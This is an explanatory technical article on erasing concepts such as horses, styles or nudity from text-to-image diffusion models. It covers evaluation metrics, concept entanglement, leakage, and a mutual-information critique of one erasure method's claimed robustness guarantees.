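# Concept entanglement and the fidelity cost of erasing concepts from generative models

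## What is concept erasure, and how is its damage measured?

Concept erasure means changing a trained generative model so that it no longer produces a target concept, such as an object, a painter's style, a celebrity's face or nudity. Most of the research concerns text-to-image models, which turn a written prompt into a picture. Researchers have no standard definition of "concept", but *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) sorts the usual targets into objects, celebrities, artistic styles, intellectual property such as Mickey Mouse, and not-safe-for-work content.

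A concept is entangled when it shares content or internal structure with things the model should still produce, and removing it tends to damage those things. For example, erasing "horse", the running example below, can damage images of donkeys, which look like horses, and of racetracks, where horses appear whether or not the prompt names them.

### How a text-to-image diffusion model works

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. Its training starts from the opposite process: take an image x₀ and add a little random noise to it, over and over for T steps, until nothing recognisable remains. In the form that Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, give, each step shrinks the previous image slightly and mixes in Gaussian noise:

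xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · (fresh noise)

The number βₜ, fixed in advance, sets how much noise step t adds. A neural network receives the noisy image xₜ, the step number t and the accompanying text y, and predicts the noise. Training minimises the average squared error, ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, y)‖², where ε is the actual noise and ε̂ is the network's prediction. To produce a new image, the program starts from pure noise and gradually removes the predicted noise, typically in about 50 steps.

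Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used in most erasure research, runs this process on a compressed version of the image. An autoencoder compresses the image into a small array of numbers before noise is added, then expands the result back into a picture at the end (Kim and Qi, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*).

The text gets in through a mechanism called cross-attention. First a text encoder turns each token of the prompt (a word or part of one) into a vector. The encoder usually comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Inside the denoising network, every location in the image then forms a query vector, while every token supplies a key and a value. The better a token's key matches a location's query, the more of that token's value flows into that location:

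Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and softmax turns a row of match scores into positive weights that add up to one. One matrix produces the keys from the text vectors, and another produces the values. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) locates the link between a word and its visual meaning in this mechanism, which is why many erasure methods edit those two matrices.

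One more ingredient is guidance. At each step the program runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̂(guided) = ε̂(xₜ, t, ∅) + α · [ε̂(xₜ, t, y) − ε̂(xₜ, t, ∅)]

With α = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Erasure experiments commonly use α = 7.5, which pushes the image much harder towards the text. The term in brackets is the change in predicted noise due to the words. If adding "horse" to a prompt didn't change the prediction, this term would be zero and guidance would have no effect.

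### Why erase after training, and by what means

Researchers give mostly legal reasons for removing a concept from a finished model. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) lists privacy rights, copyright, trademarks and safety rules. Gandikota and colleagues describe the weaknesses of two more obvious remedies. A developer could remove the unwanted pictures from the training data and retrain the model, but retraining is expensive and the result is hard to predict, since removing one kind of undesired content can expose another. A filter on the outputs is cheap, but anyone with an open model's code and weights can switch it off.

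Erasure also differs from machine unlearning in the strict sense, which removes the influence of particular training examples. According to Xie and colleagues, erasure instead targets a concept, regardless of which images the model learned it from. In practice, the two ideas overlap. For example, George and colleagues call their task concept unlearning, and their ideal is a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data.

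Kim and Qi divide the methods into three families. Closed-form edits change the key and value matrices in one calculation, by solving a least-squares problem. The solution maps the vector for "horse" to the output that a substitute, such as an empty prompt, originally produced. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does this in under a minute. Fine-tuning methods train the network further. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), for instance, reverses the guidance so that the prediction for "horse" moves away from horses. The third family leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes during image generation by altering the guidance, editing the text vectors or having a language model rewrite the prompt. These interventions are easy to add, but anyone who has the weights can easily remove them.

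### Two ways to fail at erasing "horse"

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) erased "horse" from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and tested the result with four kinds of prompt. Direct prompts name the horse. Indirect prompts leave out the word and its variants but use words that often appear with it, such as "jockey", "saddle", "stable", "racetrack" and "polo", which the researchers collected from web captions that mention horses. Neighbour prompts name concepts that lie close to the target inside the model, such as donkeys and zebras. Control prompts name things with no evident relation to it, such as a cactus or a jellyfish.

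The comparison covered thirteen methods, but two are enough to show the problem. ESD is fairly gentle. STEREO uses more aggressive fine-tuning, which searches for text vectors that bring the target concept back and then erases those as well.

| Model | Direct prompts: no horse | Indirect prompts: horse appears | Neighbours preserved | Controls preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0% | 75.5% | 100% | 100% |
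| After ESD | 80% | 33.5% | 81% | 97% |
| After STEREO | 100% | 7.5% | 15% | 27% |

Leakage occurs when a model still generates a concept that was supposed to be erased. For example, after ESD erases horses, a prompt about a jockey still produces a horse one time in three. Wang and colleagues trace this to the text encoder, which handles a prompt rather like a bag of words. Evidence for a horse is spread over all the words that tend to accompany one, so removing the effect of one word leaves the effects of the others in place. STEREO prevents most of this leakage, but it also makes the model generate donkeys incorrectly. This is collateral damage, a loss of quality or accuracy on concepts that were meant to stay.

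The controls in the last column help separate general damage from damage due to a concept's resemblance to horses. After STEREO the controls also fell, to 27%, so on this target the method did a lot of general harm in addition to any harm from resemblance. After ESD the controls barely changed, so the loss among neighbours looks selective.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of spillover. Erasing "koala" degraded images of tree kangaroos, and erasing the painter Bosch weakened the style of Altdorfer. Across ten object targets, the unedited model's images of visually similar things matched their prompts 85% of the time. After erasure, this rate fell to between 64% and 67% for four of the five methods tested. It was 82.7% for UCE, but UCE also erased the least. Its images still registered as the target 42% of the time, compared with 8%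 to 25% for the other methods.

### What the classifier scores miss

The percentages in the table come from a classifier that checks each image for a concept. Erasure accuracy is the share of images from direct prompts in which the classifier does not detect the target. Papers differ in what they call their measure and in whether a higher score is better. Kim and Qi's "erasure success rate" is the share of images that still contain the concept, so lower is better, while the "forgetting success rate" in *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) is the share that no longer contain it. For neighbours and controls, Wang and colleagues divide the classifier's accuracy after erasure by its accuracy before, then average over the concepts. They need the division because the classifier agreed with the prompt on only 71% of the unedited model's images in the horse test set.

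Erasure accuracy on direct prompts doesn't measure leakage, because those prompts all contain the word the method targeted. The classifier's mistakes also affect the score. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a model that sometimes produced a dog after "cat" was erased, and the classifier could still count the dog as a cat. A coarser test in *Concept Acupuncturist* checks only whether CLIP places the image nearer to a description of the target than to an unrelated text, so it might well count a donkey as a horse.

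Wang and colleagues did check their classifier, which chooses among 65 labels. It recognised 97% of the target images and raised false alarms on 0.55% of images of the study's other targets, which for the horse test were dogs, cats, bears and castles. A horse is easy to tell from a castle, but the neighbour score depends on telling a horse from a donkey or a mule, which the check did not test.

Neighbour scores also depend on which concepts are chosen as neighbours. The seven used for "horse" were pony, mare, donkey, zebra, stallion, foal and mule. Mares, stallions and foals are horses, so a model that could no longer produce any horse would fail on them, and the score would count this as damage. When Amara and colleagues erase "cat", they want "kitten" and "tabby" to be erased too, and they expect tigers and cheetahs to survive. Wang's team, however, lists kitten among the neighbours of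 "cat" to be preserved. Losing "kitten" therefore counts as a success in one benchmark and as damage in the other, so neighbour scores from different studies should not be compared without checking which neighbours each study used.

### What FID and CLIP score miss

The other common scores dispense with labels. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares two collections of images. It passes both through an image-recognition network called Inception, summarises each collection by the mean μ and covariance Σ of the resulting features, and computes

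FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower means more alike. The erased model's images usually come from the captions of COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and the other collection is either the real photographs or the output of the unedited model. The choice changes the question: the first asks whether the pictures still look like photographs, the second whether the model has changed.

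The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. It is the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors, usually multiplied by 100, and Stable Diffusion v1.5 averages about 31.5 on COCO captions. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* treats any score above 30 after erasure as a minimal drop. But on prompts for the target concept itself, a lower score means stronger removal, as *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) explains. Because the score covers the whole caption, a malformed donkey in an otherwise correct field may lower it very little. Amara and colleagues therefore add a test that turns the prompt into separate questions and has a vision-language model answer them from the image, which shows which detail is missing.

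FID depends heavily on the number of images used to compute it, so FID scores from papers with different sample sizes are not comparable. In *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), the same unedited model scores 115.27 on 480 COCO images and 21.32 on 10,000.

A worse problem is that FID averages over all the test images, so it can hide severe damage to a few of them. Suppose a share s of the test images shows donkeys, and erasure shifts the average features of those images by a vector d while leaving the rest unchanged. The overall mean then moves by s·d, and the first term of the FID, measured against the unedited model, is s²‖d‖². If donkeys make up one image in a hundred, that term is ten thousand times smaller than it would be if computed on the donkey images alone. COCO captions were not selected for closeness to the target, and *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that most of what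 they describe is only weakly related to it.

Moon and colleagues found that FID can miss damage to related concepts. They erased ten fictional characters, one at a time, with several methods, and for each character they also tested the 100 dictionary words whose CLIP vectors were closest to it. With a method called MACE, the average FID against real photographs was 12.99, slightly better than the unedited model's 13.20, yet accuracy on the related words fell from 0.578 to 0.383. For example, before the yellow cartoon creature Pikachu was erased, eight in ten images for the prompt "a photo of banana" showed a banana. Afterwards, only four in ten did with MACE and two in ten with ESD, and the banana in the printed MACE example was the wrong colour. With only ten images per word, the figure for any single word is not very reliable, but the average over all the words and characters is based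 on far more images.

The results of George and colleagues show that FID can rank two methods in the wrong order for how well they preserve related styles. When styles were erased, DUO had a better FID than UCE, 9.0 against 14.8, but kept related styles only 49% of the time, while UCE kept them 93% of the time. Part of UCE's advantage comes from erasing less, since it removed the target style in 29% of tests and DUO removed it in 56%, but FID still misranks the two methods on preserving related styles.

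FID can also stay nearly flat while individual pictures change considerably, because it compares whole collections of images. When Gandikota and colleagues raised the number of erased artists from one to 100, FID went from 14.37 to 15.09, compared with 14.49 for the original model. They also used LPIPS to measure the perceptual difference between the pictures that the original and edited models produced from the same prompt and starting noise. Over the same range, it rose from 0.05 to 0.30.

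FID is still in use in 2026, but the better evaluations now report more than one kind of preservation. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) measures concepts from the target's own domain separately from 5,000 general COCO captions, and replaces FID with CMMD, a distance between collections of CLIP vectors. In both cases, the erased model is compared with the pretrained one, which is convenient but slightly wrong for some prompts. If the erased concept is horses and the pretrained model generated them for "a day at the races", a correctly erased model should generate something else. The right reference for such prompts would be the retrained model that George's team treats as the ideal, but hardly anyone can afford to train one.

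### Entropy and mutual information

All these scores describe a model after erasure. They don't measure how closely the target concept was related to the other images beforehand. Theories of entanglement quantify that relationship with mutual information, which is defined in terms of entropy.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a quantity A takes each value a with probability p(a), its entropy is

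H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

When there are only two outcomes, with probabilities p and 1 − p, this becomes the binary entropy

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin has an entropy of h(0.5) = 1 bit. An outcome that is sure to happen has 0 bits, and an event that happens one time in a hundred has about 0.08 bits, because guessing that it won't happen is nearly always right.

Now suppose that 100 prompts, none of which mentions a horse, give the following images. The counts are invented.

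| Setting in the prompt | Horse in the image | No horse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Elsewhere | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Someone who knows only the totals faces a 20% chance of a horse, and so an uncertainty of h(0.2) = 0.722 bits. Learning the setting changes the odds. At the racetrack a horse appears in 18 of 20 images, which leaves h(0.9) = 0.469 bits. Elsewhere it appears in 2 of 80, which leaves h(0.025) = 0.169 bits. Weighted by how often each setting occurs, the uncertainty that remains is

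0.2 × 0.469 + 0.8 × 0.169 = 0.229 bits

The mutual information is the reduction, 0.722 − 0.229 = 0.493 bits. In general,

I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A)

where H(B|A) is the average uncertainty about B that remains once A is known. The quantity is symmetric: the presence of a horse reveals exactly as much about the setting as the setting reveals about the horse. Had horses appeared in 4 of the 20 racetrack images and 16 of the 80 others, the chance would have been 20% in both rows, and the mutual information zero.

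Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either quantity. In the table the limit is 0.722 bits, so the setting accounts for about two thirds of the uncertainty about whether a horse will appear. If horses appeared in only one image in a hundred, the limit would be 0.08 bits, however strongly they were associated with the racetrack.

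## How can mutual information express a concept's entanglement?

Horses appear in images of racetracks even when the prompt doesn't mention them, and a definition of entanglement should turn that tendency into a number. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, the 2025 paper that introduces an erasure method called SCORE, offers such a definition. It starts from a variable C, which equals 1 when the prompt contains the target concept and 0 when it does not, and a variable X for the resulting image. SCORE tries to give both groups of prompts the same distribution of images:

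P(X | C = 1) = P(X | C = 0)

During training, a second network, called a discriminator, predicts from an image X whether the prompt contained the concept (C), while the image model learns to produce images that make this prediction harder. If even the best possible discriminator does no better than chance, the images carry no information about C, which is equivalent to I(C;X) = 0.

The paper then defines the entanglement of a concept c as

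E(c) = I(C; X¬c)

where X¬c stands for images from unrelated prompts, those that don't explicitly mention c. The intuition is that if pictures of racetracks already carry information about horses, removing that information must alter pictures of racetracks. A concept that left no trace in unrelated images would have no such cost. The paper's example of an entangled concept is "dog", which it links to pets, animals and the outdoors and contrasts with niche artistic styles. None of its experiments measures E(c) for either.

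### Why the definition always gives zero

Read literally, the formula doesn't express this intuition, because it gives E(c) = 0 for every concept. C indicates whether the prompt contains the concept, and every image in X¬c comes from a prompt that doesn't, so C is always 0. A constant has zero entropy, and mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable.

Letting C vary again doesn't help. Mutual information is defined over pairs, here a value of C and the image that goes with it, and a prompt with C = 1 never produces an image in X¬c. If each value of C were paired with an independently drawn image instead, the mutual information would again be zero.

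We can repair the definition by changing what the variables stand for or by averaging a different quantity over the unrelated images. Each repaired definition measures something different.

### Using the concept's visibility in the image

Let V equal 1 when the target is visible in the image and 0 otherwise, and use V in place of C. If a deterministic detector decides the matter, the image settles the value of V completely, so no uncertainty remains once the image is known:

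I(V; X¬c) = H(V) − H(V | X¬c) = H(V) − 0 = h(q)

Here q is the spontaneous rate, the share of images from unrelated prompts that contain the target before erasure, and h is the binary entropy. The repaired definition therefore depends only on a count of how many of those images contain the target.

The indirect prompts of Wang and colleagues illustrate this count. They are written to suggest the target, so they give much higher rates than ordinary unrelated prompts would. The rates below are for the unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4, and the entropies are calculated from them.

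| Target | Images showing the target (q) | h(q), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 9.5% | 0.453 |
| Dog | 27% | 0.841 |
| Horse | 75.5% | 0.803 |
| Bear | 85.5% | 0.597 |
| Cat | 96% | 0.242 |

Cats appear ten times as often as castles but get about half as many bits, because a concept that almost always appears is nearly as predictable as one that almost never does. Yet erasing cats would change almost all of those images. This problem disappears when q is below 50%, because h(q) then rises with q, but in that range h(q) ranks concepts exactly as q does, so one could report q instead.

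For rare concepts, the detector's mistakes can outweigh the real appearances. At the 0.55% false-alarm rate of Wang's classifier, a concept that never appeared would still score h(0.0055) = 0.049 bits, more than four times the true score of a style that appears in one image in a thousand. The choice of prompts also matters. Counting prompts like "A labrador on a beach" as unrelated because they don't contain the word "dog" would raise q for dogs considerably.

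Visibility also doesn't measure resemblance between concepts. A perfect horse detector returns 0 for every donkey. A model might never draw an unrequested horse, giving q = 0, and still lose its ability to draw donkeys when someone erases "horse". Measures of overlap inside the model, such as the coefficient κ, address that kind of entanglement.

### Using the prompt's topic

Another repair keeps V but replaces the image with the topic of the prompt, T. The question becomes how much the topic reveals about whether the target will appear:

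I(T;V) = h(q) − H(V|T)

The racetrack table was a calculation of this kind. For a comparison between a broad category and a niche style, suppose that unrelated prompts fall into two equally common topics, parks and kitchens. All the numbers here are invented. Dogs appear in 20% of the park images and none of the kitchen images, so q is 10%, and

I(T;V) = h(0.1) − ½h(0.2) − ½h(0) = 0.469 − 0.361 − 0 = 0.108 bits

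Now suppose a niche style appears in 0.2% of the images on one topic and none on the other. Then q is 0.1%, and

I(T;V) = h(0.001) − ½h(0.002) − ½h(0) = 0.0114 − 0.0104 − 0 = 0.001 bits

The dog scores about a hundred times higher, as the SCORE paper's intuition would suggest. But the whole difference comes from frequency. Both concepts occur in only one topic, so seeing either one identifies the topic with certainty, which is worth one bit. The dog supplies that bit in one image out of ten and the style in one out of a thousand. (The absence of a dog is also weak evidence for kitchens, which accounts for the remaining 0.008 bits.)

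With other invented numbers, the ranking reverses:

| Invented case | q | h(q), in bits | I(T;V), in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in 20% of images on one topic, 0% on the other | 10% | 0.469 | 0.108 |
| Niche style in 0.2% of images on one topic, 0% on the other | 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Dog in 10% of images on both topics | 10% | 0.469 | 0 |
| Niche style in 80% of images on a topic that makes up 1% of prompts, never elsewhere | 0.8% | 0.067 | 0.060 |

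The last row might describe a painter's style that the model applies to nearly every village under a night sky. It scores far above the dog, which is spread evenly across topics and scores zero. So a concept's entanglement on this measure depends on how often it appears without being requested and how closely its appearances follow the topic, and not on its breadth alone.

In the third row, the topic doesn't help predict whether a dog appears, but a method would still have to change a tenth of all images to remove the dog, the same share as in the first row. q is therefore a better guide than topic information to how much erasure must change. Topic information is more relevant to leakage, because it reflects how much a person could raise the chance of a dog by choosing the setting.

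The score also depends on the list of topics. Splitting a topic into finer ones can raise I(T;V) but never lower it, and I(T;V) cannot exceed h(q). In the first row, 0.361 bits of uncertainty remain once the topic is known. More detailed topics might explain some of that, and the random starting noise might explain the rest. Scores for two concepts are therefore comparable only if they are computed with the same prompts and topics.

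In *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest a related approach, which treats two concepts as entangled when they are statistically dependent, meaning that p(Y₁,Y₂) ≠ p(Y₁)p(Y₂). They raise the idea after mixed results on closely related classes. When their method erased bird species, accuracy on neighbouring species was 47.5%, against 78.3% for SalUn, a rival method that had retrained on images of those neighbours.

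Dependence may not be the right description of that problem. If Y₁ and Y₂ record whether an image shows each of two similar bird species, they are dependent mainly because a picture of one species seldom includes the other. Mutual information measures this dependence but not whether the birds look alike.

For a finer analysis, Cheng and colleagues point to *DiffusionPID* (2024), which splits the information that phrases carry about an image into unique information, which only one phrase supplies, redundant information, which either phrase supplies, and synergistic information, which only the combination supplies. In a prompt with both "jockey" and "saddle", much of the evidence for a horse is probably redundant, which a single total for the prompt would not show.

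### Averaging the pointwise information

The last repair replaces the yes-or-no question of visibility with a comparison of probabilities. The pointwise information between an image x and the text c is

i(x;c) = log [p(x|c) / p(x)]

which is positive if the text makes the image more probable and negative if it makes it less so. As Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, explain, averaging this quantity over the joint distribution of images and texts gives the mutual information. The joint distribution pairs each image with its own text. The repair instead scores images from unrelated prompts against the text c, which didn't produce them.

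Write p¬c for the distribution of those images, p_c for the distribution of images when the prompt is c, and p for the distribution without any text. Inside the logarithm, one can multiply and divide by p¬c(x):

log [p_c(x) / p(x)] = log [p¬c(x) / p(x)] − log [p¬c(x) / p_c(x)]

Averaging both sides over the unrelated images gives

average of i(x;c) = KL(p¬c‖p) − KL(p¬c‖p_c)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(a‖b) is the average of log [a(x)/b(x)] over images x drawn from a. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. So the average over the unrelated images is positive when they fit the prompt "horse" better than no prompt.

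It can also be negative, unlike mutual information. If the unrelated images have the same distribution as images made without text, the first divergence is zero and the result is −KL(p‖p_c), which is negative for any concept whose name affects the images.

Another invented example shows how far below zero the score can fall. Suppose we record only whether an image shows a horse. Horses appear in 10% of images made without text and 95% of images made for the prompt "horse". An image with a horse then scores log₂(0.95/0.10) = 3.25 bits, and an image without one scores log₂(0.05/0.90) = −4.17 bits. If 20% of unrelated images show a horse, twice the rate without text, the average is still −2.69 bits. It becomes positive only when more than 56% of unrelated images show a horse. An entangled concept can therefore score zero or below, so a negative score doesn't mean that erasure would be harmless.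 Scores are also difficult to compare between concepts, because they depend on how strongly each concept's name changes the images.

This repair does have one advantage over counting visible horses, because it can capture resemblances that a horse detector would miss. For example, a picture of a donkey in a field may be more probable under the prompt "horse" than under no prompt. Its pointwise information would then be positive even though it shows no horse.

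Kong and colleagues also give a version of pointwise information that is never negative, based on the squared difference between the model's noise predictions with and without the text. Both versions average to the mutual information over matched pairs of images and texts, but they can disagree over unmatched pairs. For example, the text "horse" might well worsen the noise prediction for a picture of a jellyfish. The ordinary pointwise information would then be negative, but the squared difference would still be positive. A high average of the non-negative version over unrelated images could therefore mean either that the images resemble horses or that they clash with the text.

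### Independence is not absence

A separate problem with SCORE's goal for the erased model, I(C;X) = 0, is that a model can meet it and still draw the concept. The goal requires only that mentioning the concept makes no difference to the images. For example, suppose a model puts a dog in 10% of its images whatever the prompt, and nothing else in the images depends on whether the prompt mentions dogs. Then P(X | C = 1) = P(X | C = 0), so I(C;X) = 0.

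A concept's absence from a model's images also does not imply that the images are independent of whether the prompt mentioned it. If a model draws a cat whenever someone requests a dog, it produces no dogs, but the extra cats reveal which prompts mentioned one. Even a model that left the dog out would probably draw more parks and sofas for those prompts than for others, and a good discriminator could use that difference to tell the prompts apart.

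A concept can be nearly independent of the prompt and still appear in the images, as watermarks do in Stable Diffusion. In *Implicit Concept Removal of Diffusion Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found watermarks in 11% of the images generated from one set of prompts that didn't mention them. Adding the word "watermark" made almost no difference. Across 1,000 samples, the correlation between asking for a watermark and getting one was −0.08, which for two yes-or-no variables corresponds to about 0.005 bits of mutual information. The paper's p-value of 0.21 is inconsistent with that correlation, which would give about 0.01 if the 1,000 samples were independent, but the link is weak in either case. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model learned from watermarked pictures whose captions didn't mention the watermark. For the watermark itself, the model therefore nearly meets SCORE's criterion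 before any erasure.

Absence and independence are easy to confuse. Cheng and colleagues define thorough erasure as absence, meaning that p(y|x), the probability that an ideal classifier finds the erased concept y in a generated image x, approaches zero. But they train the model for independence, teaching it to respond to the concept's name as the original model responds to no text. If the original model shows a dog in 10% of the images it generates without text, a perfectly trained model would still show one in 10% of its images for the prompt "dog".

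In the main test, about 19% of the images for erased objects still showed the object. The benchmark has only 20 objects, so if the original model drew them about equally often without a text prompt, each would appear in roughly 5% of images. Most of the 19% would then come from incomplete training or classifier error, and the choice of goal would explain only a small part.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish two ways erasure might work. In avoidance, the method redirects the model when a prompt names the concept, but the underlying knowledge may survive. In removal, the method lowers the likelihood that the model generates the concept. The abstract of the conference version specifies the unconditional likelihood, which is the one that matters for whether the concept is absent from the model.

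To tell the two apart, they searched for text vectors that would bring erased concepts back. After erasure with UCE, a classifier found the concept in only 4.4% of images from ordinary prompts, but in 71.2% of images from the optimised vectors. With STEREO, the rate rose only from 0% to 6.3%. The stronger removal did more damage to unrelated concepts, on which accuracy was 52.8% with STEREO and 75.0% with UCE.

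### Does zero information make a concept unrecoverable?

*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* presents I(C;X) = 0 as a security guarantee. According to one of its lemmas, if the images carry no information about C, then images from any distribution of adversarial prompts carry none either, so rephrasing cannot recover the concept. The proof assumes that the adversarial images come from the same distribution P(X|C) as the ordinary ones. But P(X|C = 0) is an average over many prompts, and an attacker can choose the most useful ones.

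An invented example shows that the lemma is false. Suppose images differ only in whether they show a dog. Of 100 ordinary prompts that don't mention dogs, ten describe a leash and always produce a dog, while the other 90 never do. Every prompt that names a dog produces one 10% of the time. Both groups of prompts therefore produce dogs in 10% of images, so I(C;X) = 0. An attacker who uses only the leash prompts gets a dog every time. If half of the attacker's prompts describe a leash and half name a dog, the images carry 0.758 bits about C, but the lemma implies that they carry none.

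Another theorem in the paper states that if I(C;X) = 0, adding an independent concept C′ to the prompt, as in "dog in Van Gogh style", cannot restore the dependence, so I(C;X|C′) = 0. This implication fails when the information is synergistic. For example, a model might draw a dog when the prompt contains either "dog" or "Van Gogh" but not both. If each appears independently in half of all prompts, half of the images show a dog whether or not the prompt contains "dog", so the image alone gives no information about C. But once we know whether the prompt contains "Van Gogh", the image determines C exactly, so I(C;X|C′) is one bit. The paper excludes these difficult cases by assuming that the concepts are disentangled.

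According to a further theorem, an attacker's chance of extracting the concept falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The argument is that an attacker can only guess if the series of images carries no information about C. But C is whether the prompt contained the concept, which the attacker already knows from writing the prompt. The attacker wants a picture of a dog. The model that puts a dog in 10% of its images has a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of producing at least one in n attempts, which is 65% after ten attempts and 99.5% after fifty.

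Despite these flaws, SCORE performed well in the paper's test with adversarial rephrasings, where attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 18.5% and 25.7% for two earlier methods. This result doesn't guarantee similar protection against other prompts, and the paper acknowledges that highly novel paraphrases or composite prompts may still bring back traces of a concept.

To guarantee that a concept is absent, erasure has to limit what each prompt can produce. Wang and colleagues define erasure as robust if, for every prompt, the probability that the image shows the target is at most some small number r, the residual rate. An attacker who makes n attempts then succeeds with probability at most n·r, however they choose the prompts. When r is below one half, knowing whether the target is visible also gives at most h(r) bits of information about the prompt, a bound that shrinks to zero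 along with r.

No experiment can try every prompt, so a measured r is a lower estimate of the true value. The definition also covers only text prompts. Lu and colleagues ran the first ten of 50 denoising steps with the original model and the rest with a model from which STEREO had erased the concept, and the concept reappeared in 21.2% of cases.

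## How can this information be estimated from a real model?

The pointwise information between an image x and a text c depends on two probabilities, p(x|c) and p(x). A diffusion model outputs predictions of noise, not these probabilities. Researchers can estimate the probabilities from the errors in those predictions, or they can train a separate classifier to distinguish images of the concept from other images.

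### From denoising errors to probabilities

Kong and colleagues build on a 2005 theorem by Guo, Shamai and Verdú about signals mixed with Gaussian noise. Let γ be the signal-to-noise ratio, and let I(γ) be the information that the noisy image carries about the clean one. Then

dI/dγ = ½ · mmse(γ)

where mmse(γ) is the smallest average squared error with which any method could reconstruct the clean image. The idea is that a slightly cleaner copy adds a lot of information if the image was still hard to reconstruct, and very little if it was already easy.

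A version of the theorem also holds for a single image. Adding up the errors over all noise levels, from pure noise to a clean picture, gives the image's log probability:

−log p(x) = ½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x_λ)‖² dλ + constant

Here λ is the logarithm of γ, x_λ is the image with noise added at that level, ε is the noise, ε̂ is the best possible prediction of it, and E averages over random draws of the noise. So an image is probable if its noise is easy to predict. The same formula holds for p(x|y) when the network also receives the text y. The constant doesn't depend on the text, so it disappears when we subtract one formula from the other:

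log [p(x|y) / p(x)] = ½ ∫ E[‖ε − ε̂(x_λ)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(x_λ|y)‖²] dλ

The pointwise information therefore measures how much the text helps the network predict the noise. If adding "horse" reduces the error on a picture of a donkey, the picture has positive pointwise information with "horse".

In practice this estimate fluctuates a lot, because it is a small difference between two large errors. Kong and colleagues generally prefer the non-negative form from the last section, which is steadier:

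½ ∫ E‖ε̂(x_λ) − ε̂(x_λ|y)‖² dλ

To see how the two forms are related, write a for the prediction without text and b for the prediction with it. Then

‖ε − a‖² − ‖ε − b‖² = ‖a − b‖² + 2(a − b)·(b − ε)

The last term averages to zero over images that belong to the text y. b is the best possible prediction for those images, so its error can't be correlated with anything computed from the noisy image and the text. If it were, one could use the correlation to improve the prediction.

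For a single image, the last term need not be zero. Suppose the image is one number and the actual noise is 1. In one case the text moves the prediction from 0.6 to 1, and in another it moves it from 0.9 to 0.5. The squared difference between the predictions is 0.16 in both cases, but the text reduces the squared error by 0.16 in the first and increases it by 0.24 in the second.

### Which form suits unrelated images?

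Images from unrelated prompts don't belong to the text "horse", so for them the last term doesn't average out.

If the unrelated images have the same distribution as images made without text, the log ratio averages to −KL(p‖p_c), as in the last section, while the squared form averages to +KL(p‖p_c). In the earlier invented example, with horses in 10% of images made without text and 95% of those made for the prompt "horse", the log ratio would average −3.43 bits and the squared form +3.43 bits. The squared form would thus be highest for the concepts that least resemble ordinary images, which is nearly the reverse of what a measure of entanglement should do. An estimate of the average pointwise information should use the difference of errors, even though the difference is noisier.

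Later papers don't always distinguish the two forms. Both *DiffusionPID* and Cheng and colleagues, whose erasure method minimises this information, write the squared form as if it equalled the log ratio for each image.

### The procedure, step by step

Adapted to the score of a target such as "horse" on unrelated images, the method of Kong and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Generate an image from an unrelated prompt, such as "a day at the races", and keep its compressed version x.
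2. Draw a noise level λ at random from a fixed distribution with density w(λ), and draw fresh Gaussian noise ε.
3. Mix the two: x_λ = √σ(λ) · x + √σ(−λ) · ε, where σ(λ) = 1/(1 + e^−λ).
4. Run the denoising network twice on x_λ, once with the text "horse" and once with an empty prompt.
5. Take the squared error of the prediction without text, subtract the squared error of the prediction with text, and divide by w(λ). The division stops the levels drawn most often from counting for too much.
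6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 and average the results. Half of this average is the pointwise information in nats, and dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits.
7. Repeat everything for many unrelated prompts and average again.

For w(λ), Kong and colleagues use a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution with the extremes cut off, because very high and very low noise levels contribute almost nothing. In one experiment, they drew 100 noise levels for each image-text pair. With one noise draw per level, this takes 200 runs of the network, about twice as many as generating the image in 50 guided steps.

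That experiment tested whether the squared form could pick an image's true caption over scrambled versions. On captions describing relations between objects, its accuracy was 69.1%, compared with 51.4% for a CLIP model with the same text encoder and 50% for guessing.

In another experiment, more relevant to leakage, Kong and colleagues removed a word from a prompt and measured how much the image changed. The best predictor of the change was the word's conditional information, meaning what the word adds once the rest of the prompt is known. For a picture of a woman in a hospital, "bed" had little conditional information, and removing it had no effect. Similarly, "horse" may add little to a prompt that already mentions a jockey and a racetrack, which would help explain leakage.

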